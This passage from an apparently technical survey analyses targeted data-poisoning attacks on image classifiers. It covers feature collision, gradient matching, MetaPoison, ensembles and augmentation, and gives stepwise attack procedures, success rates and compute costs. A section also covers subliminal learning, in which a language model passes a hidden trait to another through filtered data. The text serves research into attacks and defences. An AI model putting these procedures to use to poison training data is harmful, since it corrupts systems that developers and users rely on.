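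Some of the low rates may also be partly due to chance. Without poison, last layers trained on the two other architectures misclassify about 20–25% of test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, 2–3% of random targets would get the attacker's label anyway.

Transfer rates were probably higher in the original papers because conditions were easier for the attacker. Zhu et al. and Aghakhani et al. used 12 to 18 surrogates instead of one, allowed pixel changes about three times as large, and, in their main tests, pretrained the surrogates and victims on the same images.

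### Victims trained from scratch

In the from-scratch trials on CIFAR-10, feature collision succeeded four times in 300, Convex Polytope twice and Bullseye Polytope seven times. Clean networks of two of the three architectures misclassify 5–7% of test images, so chance alone would produce a success rate of a little under 1%. There is therefore little sign that feature collision or Convex Polytope worked. On TinyImageNet, feature collision succeeded once in 25 trials and Convex Polytope never did. Bullseye Polytope's 44% success rate there is a clear exception, which the benchmark does not explain.

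In another comparison with victims trained from scratch, Geiping and colleagues put the feature-collision and Bullseye objectives into their attack procedure, using one surrogate and a 1% poison budget. They trained 80 victims for each result.

| Objective | Six-layer ConvNet, bound of 32 levels | ResNet-18, bound of 16 levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |

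On ResNet-18, these rates amount to one and three successes. Geiping and colleagues attribute the difference to the depth of the networks, but the attacker could also make changes twice as large on the ConvNet, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. A wider bound lets more of the target's visible pattern into the poisons, which could help in the same way as the faint copies that Shafahi and colleagues blended in. The gradient-matching attack by Geiping and colleagues succeeded 90% of the time on ResNet-18 under the same conditions, so the tighter bound did not prevent poisoning in general.

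### Publicly available extractors

Shared extractors may be more common now than when researchers designed these attacks. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) argues that transfer learning is becoming the most common use of deep learning, because training large models from scratch is impractical and companies release pretrained ones. A developer who freezes a public model creates the conditions under which Bullseye Polytope did best.

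De Gaspari and colleagues also found evidence that successful poisons resemble the target's class. Their proposed defence summarises each image by the mean and variance of its features at many layers of the extractor. By this measure, poisons that worked lay among images of the target's class, while poisons that failed lay among clean images of their own class. They used small images (CIFAR-10 and a similar dataset) and assumed that the attacker knew the extractor. Their results therefore support feature overlap as the explanation for frozen, shared extractors, but they didn't test whether two separately trained large models have similar enough features for a collision to transfer.

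## Gradient-matching poisons and the victim's training path

Feature-collision poisons mostly fail on victims trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues designed *gradient matching* for these victims. Their attack alters the poisons so that training on them moves the weights in the direction that would teach the false label.

### Copying the target's gradient

An attacker who could add the target image to the training set with the false label would need little else, because a deep network can memorise almost any example. In gradient matching, the attacker tries to get the same effect with clean-label poisons.

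Let $x_t$ be the target image, $y_{\text{adv}}$ the false label and $\hat\theta$ the surrogate's weights. If the surrogate trained on the mislabelled target, it would descend the parameter gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_t,y_{\text{adv}};\hat\theta)$. The attacker looks for changes $\Delta_i$ to $P$ poison images that make their summed gradient point the same way, by minimising

$$\mathcal B(\Delta,\hat\theta)=1-\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_t,y_{\text{adv}};\hat\theta),\;\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i+\Delta_i,y_i;\hat\theta)\Big).$$

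$\mathcal B$ is 0 when the two gradients point exactly the same way. The search has five steps:

1. The attacker trains or downloads a surrogate that has seen only clean data, and keeps its weights fixed.
2. The attacker picks $P$ training images that really belong to the class $y_{\text{adv}}$ and gives each a random change within the perturbation bound.
3. The attacker flips, shifts and crops the altered images at random, as the victim's developer probably will, and computes $\mathcal B$.
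4. The attacker differentiates $\mathcal B$ with respect to the pixels, adjusts the changes to lower it, and cuts back any change that exceeds the bound. Steps 3 and 4 repeat 250 times.
5. The attacker runs the search eight times from different random changes and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal B$.

Step 4 involves a second derivative because $\mathcal B$ already contains gradients, but the attacker never retrains the surrogate or computes gradients on the other training images. Poisoning ImageNet took less than four GPU-hours. On CIFAR-10, stopping the search after 50 steps lowered the success rate from 91% to 40%.

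Because the cosine ignores length, the poisons' gradient only has to match the direction of the target's gradient. Geiping and colleagues chose the cosine because gradient lengths vary greatly during training, so no fixed set of poisons could match them throughout. When they minimised the squared distance between the gradients instead, the success rate on a standard ResNet-18 fell to 61%, but the squared distance worked better on very narrow versions of the network.

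Gradient matching partly overlaps with feature collision. For a single image, the gradient for the last layer's weights is the outer product of the image's features and the model's error (its predicted probabilities minus the correct ones). The cosine between two images' last-layer gradients is the cosine between their features times the cosine between their errors, so similar features help the gradients match. But $\mathcal B$ covers the weights of every layer and depends on the poisons only through the sum of their gradients, so no single poison has to resemble the target. When Geiping and colleagues inspected a poisoned network's features, the poisons lay among clean images of their own class and had not collided with the target.

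### When aligned training lowers the attacker's loss

Proposition 1 in the same paper gives conditions under which ordinary training on the poisoned data also lowers the attacker's objective, $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$. Suppose the victim trains by gradient descent with step sizes $\alpha_k$:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\alpha_k\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_k).$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the average loss over the whole poisoned training set. Let $\gamma_k$ be the angle between $\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_k)$ and $\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)$, and suppose that the gradient of $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance in weight space. A standard inequality for smooth functions then bounds the attacker's loss after one step:

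$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{k+1})\le\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)-\alpha_k\lVert\nabla\mathcal L\rVert\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}\rVert\cos\gamma_k+\alpha_k^2M\lVert\nabla\mathcal L\rVert^2.$$

The middle term is the gain from alignment, and the last term covers the risk of overshooting. The gain is larger, and the attacker's loss falls, if for some fixed $\beta<1$

$$\alpha_kM<\beta\,\cos\gamma_k\,\frac{\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)\rVert}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_k)\rVert}.$$

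(The paper's main text prints this ratio of lengths upside down. The order here is the one in its appendix, and it follows from the inequality.)

For example, suppose the attacker's loss is $\tfrac12(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$, so that $M=1$, and the victim is at $(1,0)$, where the loss is 0.5 and the training gradient is about $(0.1,\,0.995)$. The attacker's gradient and the training gradient both have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.1, so the condition requires a step size below 0.1. A step of 0.09 lowers the attacker's loss to 0.495, but a step of 0.5 raises it to 0.575. Weak alignment therefore helps the attacker only if the victim takes small steps.

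The proposition also claims that if $\cos\gamma_k$ stays above some positive number from a certain step onwards, the victim approaches a stationary point of $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$, where the gradient of $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ is zero. This is too strong as stated. Suppose a victim has one weight, a training loss of $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and an attacker's loss of $\tfrac12(\theta-2)^2$. If it starts from 0 with a step size of 0.5, the two gradients always have the same sign, so the cosine stays at 1, and the step condition holds at every step. But the victim converges to 1, while the attacker's minimum is at 2. The published proof treats each step as if it were as long as the condition allows, which would require the step size to keep growing as the training gradient shrinks.

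Gradient alignment therefore ensures that each sufficiently small training step moves the victim toward misclassifying the target, but not that training gets that far. If the network fits its training data closely, the training gradient may nearly vanish before the target is misclassified.

### What the surrogate cannot guarantee

Geiping and colleagues call persistent alignment the proposition's strongest assumption. The attacker lowers $\mathcal B$ only at the surrogate's weights, and a victim trained from scratch may never have weights close to those.

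The two cosines also involve different gradients. $\mathcal B$ uses the gradient of the poisons alone, while the proposition uses the gradient of the whole training set, which is usually at least 99% clean. Suppose 1% of the images are poisons and their average gradient points exactly along the target's, so $\mathcal B=0$. If the clean images' average gradient has a component of −0.05 in that direction, the poisons' average gradient must be longer than 0.99 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 4.95 for the total gradient to have a positive component along the target's. If it is shorter, the victim moves away from the false label despite the perfect alignment.

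There is some reason to expect alignment to carry over to other weights. If the attacker could change pixels without limit, the poisons could become copies of the target. The attacker draws the poisons from the false label's class, so these copies would already have that label, and their gradients would match the target's for any weights and any architecture. Poisons within a small bound cannot become copies, and this argument does not establish how much of the alignment they keep.

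Geiping and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on poisoned data and another on clean data, and in each epoch measured the average cosine between $\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ and the gradient of each training batch. Early in training, the average was positive for both networks. It then turned negative for the network trained on clean data, which means ordinary training was making the false label less likely, but stayed positive to the end for the network trained on poisoned data.

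This is good evidence that the alignment can persist through a new initialization and a full training run. But the values are averages over whole epochs, and the cosine may have been negative at many individual steps. With batches of 128 images and a 1% budget, more than a quarter of batches contain no poison. Geiping and colleagues consider the sign of the cosine more important than its size, although the proposition's step condition depends on both. They measured only ResNet-18s, so the result does not show whether the alignment persists in a victim with another architecture.

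### Transfer from a single ResNet-18

Attack success rates suggest that gradient alignment persists in some architectures much better than in others. On the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, poisons built on one ResNet-18 succeeded against 45% of ResNet-18s, 36% of MobileNet-V2s and 8% of VGG11s trained from scratch. Feature-collision attacks succeeded 0–3% of the time on the same architectures. Gradient matching thus transfers to new initializations far better than feature collision does, but it loses most of this advantage on VGG11. VGG11 still seems vulnerable, since the rate rose to 35% when the attacker included VGG11 networks among several surrogates.

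For ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues used publicly available pretrained networks as surrogates. With a bound of 8 levels and only 0.05% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch for eight of ten targets, with one victim per target. They report that poisons built on one common architecture also worked on others.

In a more realistic test, they uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains an image classifier without revealing the classifier's design. They used a ResNet-18 as the surrogate and poisoned 0.1% of the training images, changing each pixel by at most 32 levels, four times the limit in the 80% result. In all five training runs, the false label was among the model's five most likely labels for the target, but it ranked first in only one. All five runs used the same target and poisons, so they give little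 idea of the success rate for a typical target.

The attack seems to tolerate differences in the training data. In a test on ImageNet, the developer trained on a random half of the poisoned dataset, which contained about half of the poisons, and the attacker trained the surrogate on a different random half. Four of five attacks succeeded. When each side discarded 70% of the data, three of five succeeded.

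### Gradient length as well as direction

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, argue that ignoring the length of the gradient weakens the attack. A trained surrogate already classifies the poison images correctly, so their gradients tend to be short. The target's gradient is long because its label is wrong. A small training step of size $\eta$ along a poison gradient $p$ lowers the target's loss by about

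$$\eta\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert\cos(\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{adv}},p),$$

so doubling the length of $p$ does as much as doubling the cosine. Longer poison gradients are also better able to outweigh the clean images.

Chen and colleagues therefore minimise the product of $\mathcal B$ and the squared distance between the two gradients. The table gives success rates on the same benchmark, again with a single ResNet-18 as the surrogate.

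| What the attacker minimises | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\mathcal B$ (direction only) | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Squared distance | 19% | 7% | 30% |
| Product of the two | 52% | 42% | 20% |

Each figure comes from 100 trials, so the product's advantage over $\mathcal B$ on ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 could be due to chance. The gain on VGG11 is less likely to be. The squared distance alone gave the best result on VGG11 and the worst on the other two, so the objective that works best on the surrogate's own architecture does not necessarily transfer best. Matching length can also lower the success rate. In a harder task on 100 ImageNet classes, the squared distance succeeded 17% of the time, direction alone 48% and the product 56%.

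In that task, the attacker wants the victim to misclassify a particular car from any angle but has only ten photographs of it. Chen and colleagues also ran it on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 16 levels. They used four architectures, the transformer LeViT and three convolutional networks, as both surrogates and victims.

| Surrogate | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim | LeViT victim |
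| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 90% | 41% | 17% | 10% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 61% | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| VGG11 | 80% | 74% | 84% | 61% |
| LeViT | 33% | 14% | 57% | 82% |

Poisons built on VGG11 worked on 80% of ResNet-18s, whereas poisons built on ResNet-18 worked on only 17% of VGG11s. VGG11 is not much harder to poison in general, since poisons built on VGG11 itself worked on it 84% of the time. Architectural similarity alone cannot explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. Apparently, some surrogates produce poisons that work on many architectures, while others produce poisons that exploit something peculiar to the surrogate. Chen and colleagues note that VGG11 lacks the residual connections (shortcuts that skip layers) of a ResNet, but did not test whether that is the cause.

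ResNet-18, the usual surrogate in this literature, had the lowest average of the four. The low transfer rates in earlier papers may therefore partly reflect a poor choice of surrogate.

### Targets that are easy or hard to poison

An attack's success also depends on the target image. Xu and colleagues got very uneven results from 900 gradient-matching attacks on aeroplane images, and looked for a way to predict the outcome without running the attack. They trained 100 clean networks for 40 epochs each and scored each test image by how often the networks classified it correctly across all runs and epochs. They expected high-scoring images to be hard to poison, because networks classify them correctly along almost any training path.

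Xu and colleagues then took the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images in each CIFAR-10 class and attacked each image with all nine false labels, testing each combination on eight victims, for 72,000 trials. For aeroplanes, the average success rate was 47% for the high-scoring images and 94% for the low-scoring ones. The poisons may not have caused all of this gap, because a clean network already predicted the false label for 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs of target and false label. They mention excluding these pairs only in a later comparison of false labels.

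But the trained network's confidence cannot explain the gap. In a smaller test, with aeroplanes as targets and "bird" as the false label, Xu and colleagues compared two groups of images that clean networks classified correctly with over 99% confidence on average. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on images whose predictions stayed stable during training and 91% of the time on images whose predictions were less stable.

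Poisoning more images helped only a little when the target was hard to attack. For ten hard targets (images with high scores), raising the poisoning budget from 1% to 5% increased the success rate from 64% to 73%. Attacks on ten easy targets (images with low scores) succeeded 70% of the time with a budget of just 0.1%.

The score predicts attack success much less well for ordinary targets than for extreme ones. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14. On TinyImageNet, the pattern partly reversed, and the lowest-scoring images were the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues suspect that the TinyImageNet networks were too poorly trained for their predictions to be informative. All of these attackers knew the victim's architecture, so it is unclear whether the same targets are hard to poison when the surrogate's architecture differs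 from the victim's.

### Poisoning a victim whose weights the attacker can see

An attacker who could watch the victim train would not need the alignment to persist, because they could build new poisons for each step. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies this case for availability poisons. The attacker knows the victim's current weights and adds poisons to every batch, but does not see the batch's clean images.

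At each step, the attacker uses separate data from the same source to estimate the clean gradient and computes a malicious gradient that would derail training. The attacker then searches for images and labels whose gradient is as close as possible to the malicious one. This is *gradient inversion*, which researchers first used to reconstruct private training images from their gradients. A matching image exists in the privacy setting but may not exist for a malicious gradient, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values and a network usually has far more weights.

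Approximate matches were enough to do severe damage. When poisons made up just 1% of each batch, three of four training runs of a small convolutional network diverged, even though every poison was a valid image. The malicious gradient that worked best was the average clean gradient with each entry shifted by a multiple of its standard deviation.

This worked when the victim used plain stochastic gradient descent. Against Adam, an optimizer that rescales the gradient before each step, the poisons only slowed training. In the run with the largest delay, poisons made up 20% of each batch. The network's best validation accuracy fell from 67% to 61%, and it took 34 epochs to reach that best instead of 4.

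By comparison, the fixed poison that Engstrom and colleagues built left a CIFAR-10 network at 78% accuracy with a 2.5% budget. The networks and rules differ, but the contrast suggests that committing to the poison before training starts seriously handicaps the attacker. Bouaziz and colleagues call their setting impractical for now. They leave replacing the victim's weights with a surrogate's to future work, so their results do not show how accurately an attacker would have to predict the victim's training path.

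### Alignment from a shared starting point

In one case, the alignment comes from a shared initialization, without anyone optimizing the data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) studied *subliminal learning*, in which one language model, the teacher, passes a trait to another, the student, through data that seem unrelated to the trait. They gave a teacher a preference for a certain animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and filtered out any reference to the animal. A student trained on the remaining data acquired the same preference.

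Their theorem applies when teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$. Suppose that a small amount of training moves the teacher to $\theta_0+u$. On an input $x$, its output changes by about $J(x)u$, where the matrix $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. The student, still at $\theta_0$, now takes a training step to bring its output on $x$ closer to the teacher's. If the loss is half the squared difference between the outputs, the step is

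$$s=\eta\,J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,u,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u^{\top}s=\eta\,\lVert J(x)u\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the teacher reached its new weights by a small gradient step on examples of the trait, $u$ points along the negative gradient of the trait's loss. The student's step then lowers that loss, unless $u^{\top}s$ is zero, which happens when the teacher's training did not affect its output on $x$.

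This argument uses the same matrix $J(x)$ for the teacher's change in output and the student's response. If the student starts from different weights, the two matrices differ and the product can be negative. The student's step also has to close any existing gap between the two models' outputs. This fits the results of Cloud and colleagues, who did not find transfer between independently initialized models. For poisoning, the theorem is most relevant when a developer fine-tunes the victim from a public model the attacker also has, and only while the victim and the surrogate stay close to that model's weights. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports a related, mostly much weaker effect between models with different initializations and from different families. There is no settled explanation for this effect.

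## Ensembles, unrolled training and augmentation

A gradient-matching poison built on one fixed surrogate may depend on details that the victim doesn't share. Attackers can reduce this dependence by averaging their objective over details the victim may change, such as the initial weights, the architecture, or the random flips and crops. If averaging over one of these details improves transfer, the single-surrogate poison was probably fitted to that detail.

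### Averaging over possible victims

Let $v$ be one complete set of choices by the developer, including the architecture, initial weights, batch order and augmentation. Let $\mathcal V$ be the attacker's guess about how likely each set is. The attacker then looks for the poison with the best average result:

$$\min_{\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\mathcal V}\big[\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_v(\Delta))\big]\;\approx\;\min_{\Delta}\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{v_i}(\Delta)).$$

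The right-hand side replaces the full distribution with $m$ surrogates, called an *ensemble*. In practice, the attacker also replaces $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ with something easier to compute, such as the alignment between gradients.

Suppose a poison image has two adjacent pixels, and changing them by $(\delta_1,\delta_2)$ lowers the attacker's loss by $3\delta_1-\delta_2$. If each pixel may change by at most 0.5, the best change is $(0.5,-0.5)$, which lowers the loss by 2. But a developer who flips images half the time also trains on the mirrored change, $(-0.5,0.5)$, which raises the loss by 2, so the average reduction is zero. If the attacker instead maximizes the average reduction over both orientations, $\delta_1+\delta_2$, the best change is $(0.5,0.5)$. This lowers the loss by 1 whether or not the image is flipped, which is half the reduction the first poison achieves against a victim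 that never flips.

A gain from averaging can also come from a more thorough search by the attacker. Geiping and colleagues found that restarting the search more often from new random changes raised the success rate even without additional surrogates. Restarts add no variety to the victims the attacker considers, so that gain must come from better optimisation. Tests that change the victim while keeping the poison fixed are therefore more informative than a higher success rate alone.

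### Looking two training steps ahead

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, averaged over surrogates at many stages of training. Their attack starts from a surrogate's current weights $\theta_0$ and simulates two steps of training on the poisoned data:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(\theta_0;\Delta),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(\theta_1;\Delta).$$

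The attacker computes $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$ and differentiates it through both training steps to find how each poison pixel affects the loss. This is called *unrolling* the training.

Unrolling is closely related to gradient matching. Unrolling a single small step would reward the attacker for both the alignment and the length of the training gradient, much like the objective of Chen and colleagues. Unrolling a second step also accounts for how the first one changes the gradient.

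It also roughly approximates the exact poisoning gradient, since a single step replaces the inverse Hessian with the step size $\alpha$. In the earlier example of averaging ten numbers, the Hessian was 10, and raising the poisoned number by 1 raised the fully trained weight by 0.1. With a step size of 0.05, one step raises the weight by 0.05 and two steps raise it by 0.075, so each step halves the error. But if the Hessian were 0.1, the same change in the gradient would raise the fully trained weight by 10, and two steps would cover only about 1% of that. Two steps therefore predict the final weights poorly in directions where the training loss is nearly flat. The attack can still work because the victim trains on the poison again in every epoch, and many small changes to the weights add up.

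Huang and colleagues chose two steps partly because numerical errors accumulate when the computation runs back through many steps. They also argue that an exact calculation for one initialization and one batch order would overfit the poison to that run. They saw this kind of overfitting with a single surrogate, where the poison suited that network's weights at a particular epoch and failed to steer newly initialized networks.

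Their solution has four steps, which they repeat 60 times:

1. Start with 24 surrogates at different stages of training, from almost untrained to 23 or 24 epochs.
2. Copy each surrogate, simulate two training steps on the poisoned data, and record the attacker's loss.
3. Average the 24 losses and adjust the poison pixels to lower the average.
4. Train each original surrogate normally for one more epoch. When a surrogate reaches the last epoch, replace its weights with new random ones.

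As written, step 4 of the algorithm uses the original images, not the poisoned ones. A surrogate at epoch 20 has therefore been exposed to the poison only in the two simulated steps, whereas a victim at epoch 20 has trained on it from the start. The ensemble covers different initializations and stages of training, but not the gradual change that the poison causes in the victim's weights.

### How well MetaPoison's poisons transfer

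Huang and colleagues tested MetaPoison on CIFAR-10 victims trained from scratch, with pixel changes of up to 8 levels plus a slight remapping of colours. At a 1% poison budget, it succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the architecture and which of two pairs of classes they used. The feature-collision attack never succeeded in the same setting. In a visualisation of a network fine-tuned on MetaPoison's images, the poisons' features had not collided with the target's, so feature collision cannot explain the result.

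Huang and colleagues tested transfer by building poisons on one architecture and training another on them without augmentation. Poisons built on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other two architectures, a six-layer convolutional network and VGG13. Poisons built on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20. They suggest that batch normalization, which VGG13 lacked, may keep the poison from fitting the surrogate too closely.

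Chen and colleagues later found the opposite asymmetry with gradient matching, where VGG11 was a much better surrogate for ResNet-18 than ResNet-18 was for VGG11. The two studies used different attacks, networks and targets, so neither shows that one family of architectures is generally the better surrogate. How well an architecture works as a surrogate may depend on the objective the attacker optimises.

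Huang and colleagues also uploaded poisons built on ResNet20 to Google's Cloud AutoML. They trained 20 victims, two for each of ten targets, and the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time with poison budgets as low as 0.5%. Because the AutoML victims differed from the surrogate in several unknown ways, the experiment can't show which difference caused most of the drop.

Averaging over more surrogates did not guarantee a stronger attack. In Geiping and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18 victims trained with augmentation, MetaPoison succeeded 42.5% of the time using 24 surrogates, while gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time using one. MetaPoison's settings had been tuned for a smaller perturbation bound, which may explain part of the gap.

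### What the averaging costs

Huang and colleagues count 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison image for MetaPoison, against 12,000 for the original feature-collision attack. This comparison understates MetaPoison's relative compute, because each of its simulated steps also needs the clean training data, while feature collision processes only the poison and the target.

Geiping and colleagues therefore measure the computation in epochs of ordinary training. In each round, each of 24 surrogates takes two simulated steps and one normal update, and they double this to account for differentiating through the simulated steps. Over 60 rounds, that comes to 3 × 2 × 60 × 24 = 8,640 epochs. Training the surrogates to their staggered starting points brings the total to about 8,900, enough to train more than 200 of the victims in their own experiments at 40 epochs each.

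Unrolled training is practical on CIFAR-10, where Huang and colleagues built 500 poisons with a small network in about six GPU-hours. Geiping and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 500 GPU-days on ImageNet, whereas gradient matching took under four GPU-hours. To limit computation, they used no ensembles on ImageNet and relied on restarts and augmentation.

### Building augmentation into the poison

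Averaging over flips and crops takes much less computation than averaging over networks, because the attacker can apply new random flips and crops to the poison at every step of the search, as in gradient matching. Geiping and colleagues call this *differentiable data augmentation*, since the attacker differentiates through the flips and crops to learn how to adjust the original pixels.

They tested its effect on ResNet-18 victims with a 1% budget and a bound of 16 levels, using one ResNet-18 as the surrogate. Each rate comes from ten targets and eight victims per target.

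| Attacker augments while building the poison | Developer augments while training | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 100% |
| No | Yes | 32.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 91.25% |

The poison in the first two rows was built the same way, so the fall from 100% to 32.5% comes from the victim's augmentation. The third row shows that most of this loss was avoidable. With ten targets, the standard error of the 32.5% figure is about 12 percentage points, far too small to explain the difference. Much of the first poison's strength apparently came from patterns that stop working when shifted, cropped or mirrored, and other patterns within the same bound could replace them.

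The attack in the first row reached 100% even though all 80 victims had new random weights and the attacker had averaged over neither initializations nor stages of training. Poisons therefore don't always overfit to one network, the problem that forced Huang and colleagues to use an ensemble. Gradient matching may avoid overfitting because it uses a trained surrogate and ignores the length of the gradient, although the attacker could also change pixels twice as much in this test.

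MetaPoison's poisons tolerated augmentation better, even though Huang and colleagues built them without it. Adding flips and crops to the victim's training lowered their success rate, but not drastically. One possible reason is the colour remapping, which flips and crops don't change. Another is the ensemble, since patterns that work on 24 networks may also be less sensitive to other changes.

A fourth result from Geiping and colleagues bears on that second explanation, but their table probably contains an error. They report a 78.75% success rate for poisons built on eight surrogates without augmentation, and the table lists the victims as training without it too. That would mean eight surrogates did worse than one. But the caption presents augmentation as a replacement for the eight-model ensemble, which makes sense only if the victims did augment. If they did, averaging over eight networks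 raised the success rate from 32.5% to 78.75% without the attacker flipping or cropping any images. A gain from an ensemble would then not prove that the original poison was fitted to one network's weights, because an ensemble also removes patterns that are fragile for other reasons.

Attackers can use the same approach against a defence that adds random noise to the victim's gradients. Geiping and colleagues considered an attacker who knows the noise level and adds fresh noise to the poison gradient each time they compute the alignment. They found this a good basic countermeasure to the defence. Randomness in training protects the victim less when the attacker can simulate it.

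### Four copies of one network or a mixture of six

An ensemble of identical architectures averages over initial weights, while a mixed ensemble also averages over architectures. Geiping and colleagues compared the two on the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, with a mixed ensemble that had two networks of each architecture in the table.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
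| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Mixed ensemble of six | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Using four ResNet-18s instead of one raised the rate on new ResNet-18s by ten points, though with 100 trials per figure that could be chance. It did nothing for VGG11. Averaging over four sets of weights should have reduced the effect of peculiarities in any one set, so those peculiarities were not why the poison failed on VGG11. The mixed ensemble raised the rate on VGG11 to 35%, far too large a change to be chance.

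A simple model shows why adding surrogates of the same architecture helps so little. Suppose each network's poisoning gradient is the sum of three orthogonal parts: one of length 1 shared by all networks, one of length 2 shared by networks with the same architecture, and one of length 2 specific to a single training run. The attacker moves the poison along the average of the surrogates' gradients. The table gives the cosine between this average and the gradient of a newly trained victim. If the total length of the poison's movement is limited, this cosine equals the attacker's gain as a fraction of the gain possible with full knowledge of the victim.

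| Surrogates | Victim with architecture A | Victim with architecture B | Victim with architecture D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of A | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Four of A | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Two each of A, B and C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.19 |

Adding copies of A shrinks only the part specific to each run. Even with infinitely many copies, the cosine for B would be just 0.15, because the part specific to A remains in the average. The mixed ensemble reduces that part and includes the part specific to B, so the cosine for B rises fourfold. The cosine for D, which is not in the ensemble, rises much less.

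The benchmark result resembles the figures for B. VGG11 was in the mixed ensemble, so the attacker had two surrogates with the victim's architecture. The 35% result shows that a single set of poisons can work on all three architectures within a tight bound, but not that the attacker found patterns common to all neural networks. The poisons may contain some patterns that affect ResNets and others that affect VGG11. 500 CIFAR-10 images have about 1.5 million adjustable pixel values, which is enough to hold both.

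MobileNet-V2 does not fit the simple model, because its success rate barely changed when the ensemble included two MobileNet-V2s. Perhaps ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, which both have residual connections, respond to largely the same patterns, so the extra surrogates added little. But in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, which allowed larger pixel changes, poisons built on MobileNet-V2 worked on that architecture twice as often as poisons built on ResNet-18. Or the poisons built on the mixed ensemble may have contained patterns suited to MobileNet-V2, but weaker ones, because the poisons also had to work on VGG11.

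### Architectures outside the ensemble

Leaving the victim's architecture out of an ensemble is a better test of whether the ensemble finds general patterns. Zhu and colleagues did this for some architectures in their tests on fine-tuned victims. GoogLeNet, which was not in their ensemble, resisted even the attack at several depths of the network. This suggests that ensembles mainly help with the architectures they contain. However, GoogLeNet's unusual design could also explain its resistance, and a single left-out architecture can't separate the two explanations.

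MetaPoison reported better transfer. Its 24 surrogates all had the same architecture, so every cross-architecture test used a victim architecture that was absent from the ensemble, and the best surrogate still gave success rates above 70%. Four ResNet-18s achieved only 7% on VGG11 in the benchmark, but the conditions differed. MetaPoison allowed recolouring, trained its victims without augmentation and used only a few class pairs, while the benchmark draws its targets at random.

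Zhu and colleagues also ran the feature-collision attack against an ensemble, optimizing the poisons to match the target's features in every network at once. They divided each network's error by the size of the target's feature vector so that no network would dominate. The resulting poisons often contained visible traces of the target. When the target was a fish and the poisons were photographs of hooks, one poison showed a tail and another showed almost an entire fish. Presumably all competent image classifiers respond to the target's visible content, so copying it is a reliable way to match the target's features in all of them, but it also makes the poison easier for a human to spot.

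The Convex Polytope objective avoided most of this by imposing a weaker requirement on each network. Zhu and colleagues report that its poisons also transferred better when they were built using *dropout*, which switches off a random selection of a network's neurons at each step. One surrogate then behaves like a collection of slightly different ones. This takes far less compute than training more surrogates, but every variant still has the same architecture.

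He and colleagues argue that ensembles and reinitialization take a lot of time and memory and still cannot cover all the ways a developer might retrain. A good average can also hide complete failure on some victims, as the results for four ResNet-18s on VGG11 show. He and colleagues instead optimise the poison for an approximation of the worst-case victim.

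## Loss-landscape sharpness and changed training recipes

If a poison stops working after a tiny change to the surrogate's weights, it is unlikely to work after a new training run. He et al. therefore look for poisons that still work when the surrogate's weights change slightly. This requires a measure of *sharpness*, or how fast a loss rises as the weights change.

### Three meanings of smoothness

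Researchers call a surrogate or victim "smooth" for three different reasons:

| Property | What changes | What stays nearly the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small input gradient | the pixels of one input | the model's loss on that input |
| Low loss variability | the sample of data the surrogate trains on | the surrogate's loss at the attack point |
| Low sharpness | the model's weights | the model's loss on fixed data |

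For a loss $L$ and weights $\theta$, He and colleagues use a standard definition of sharpness:

$$\text{sharpness}_\rho(\theta)=\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\rho}L(\theta+v)-L(\theta).$$

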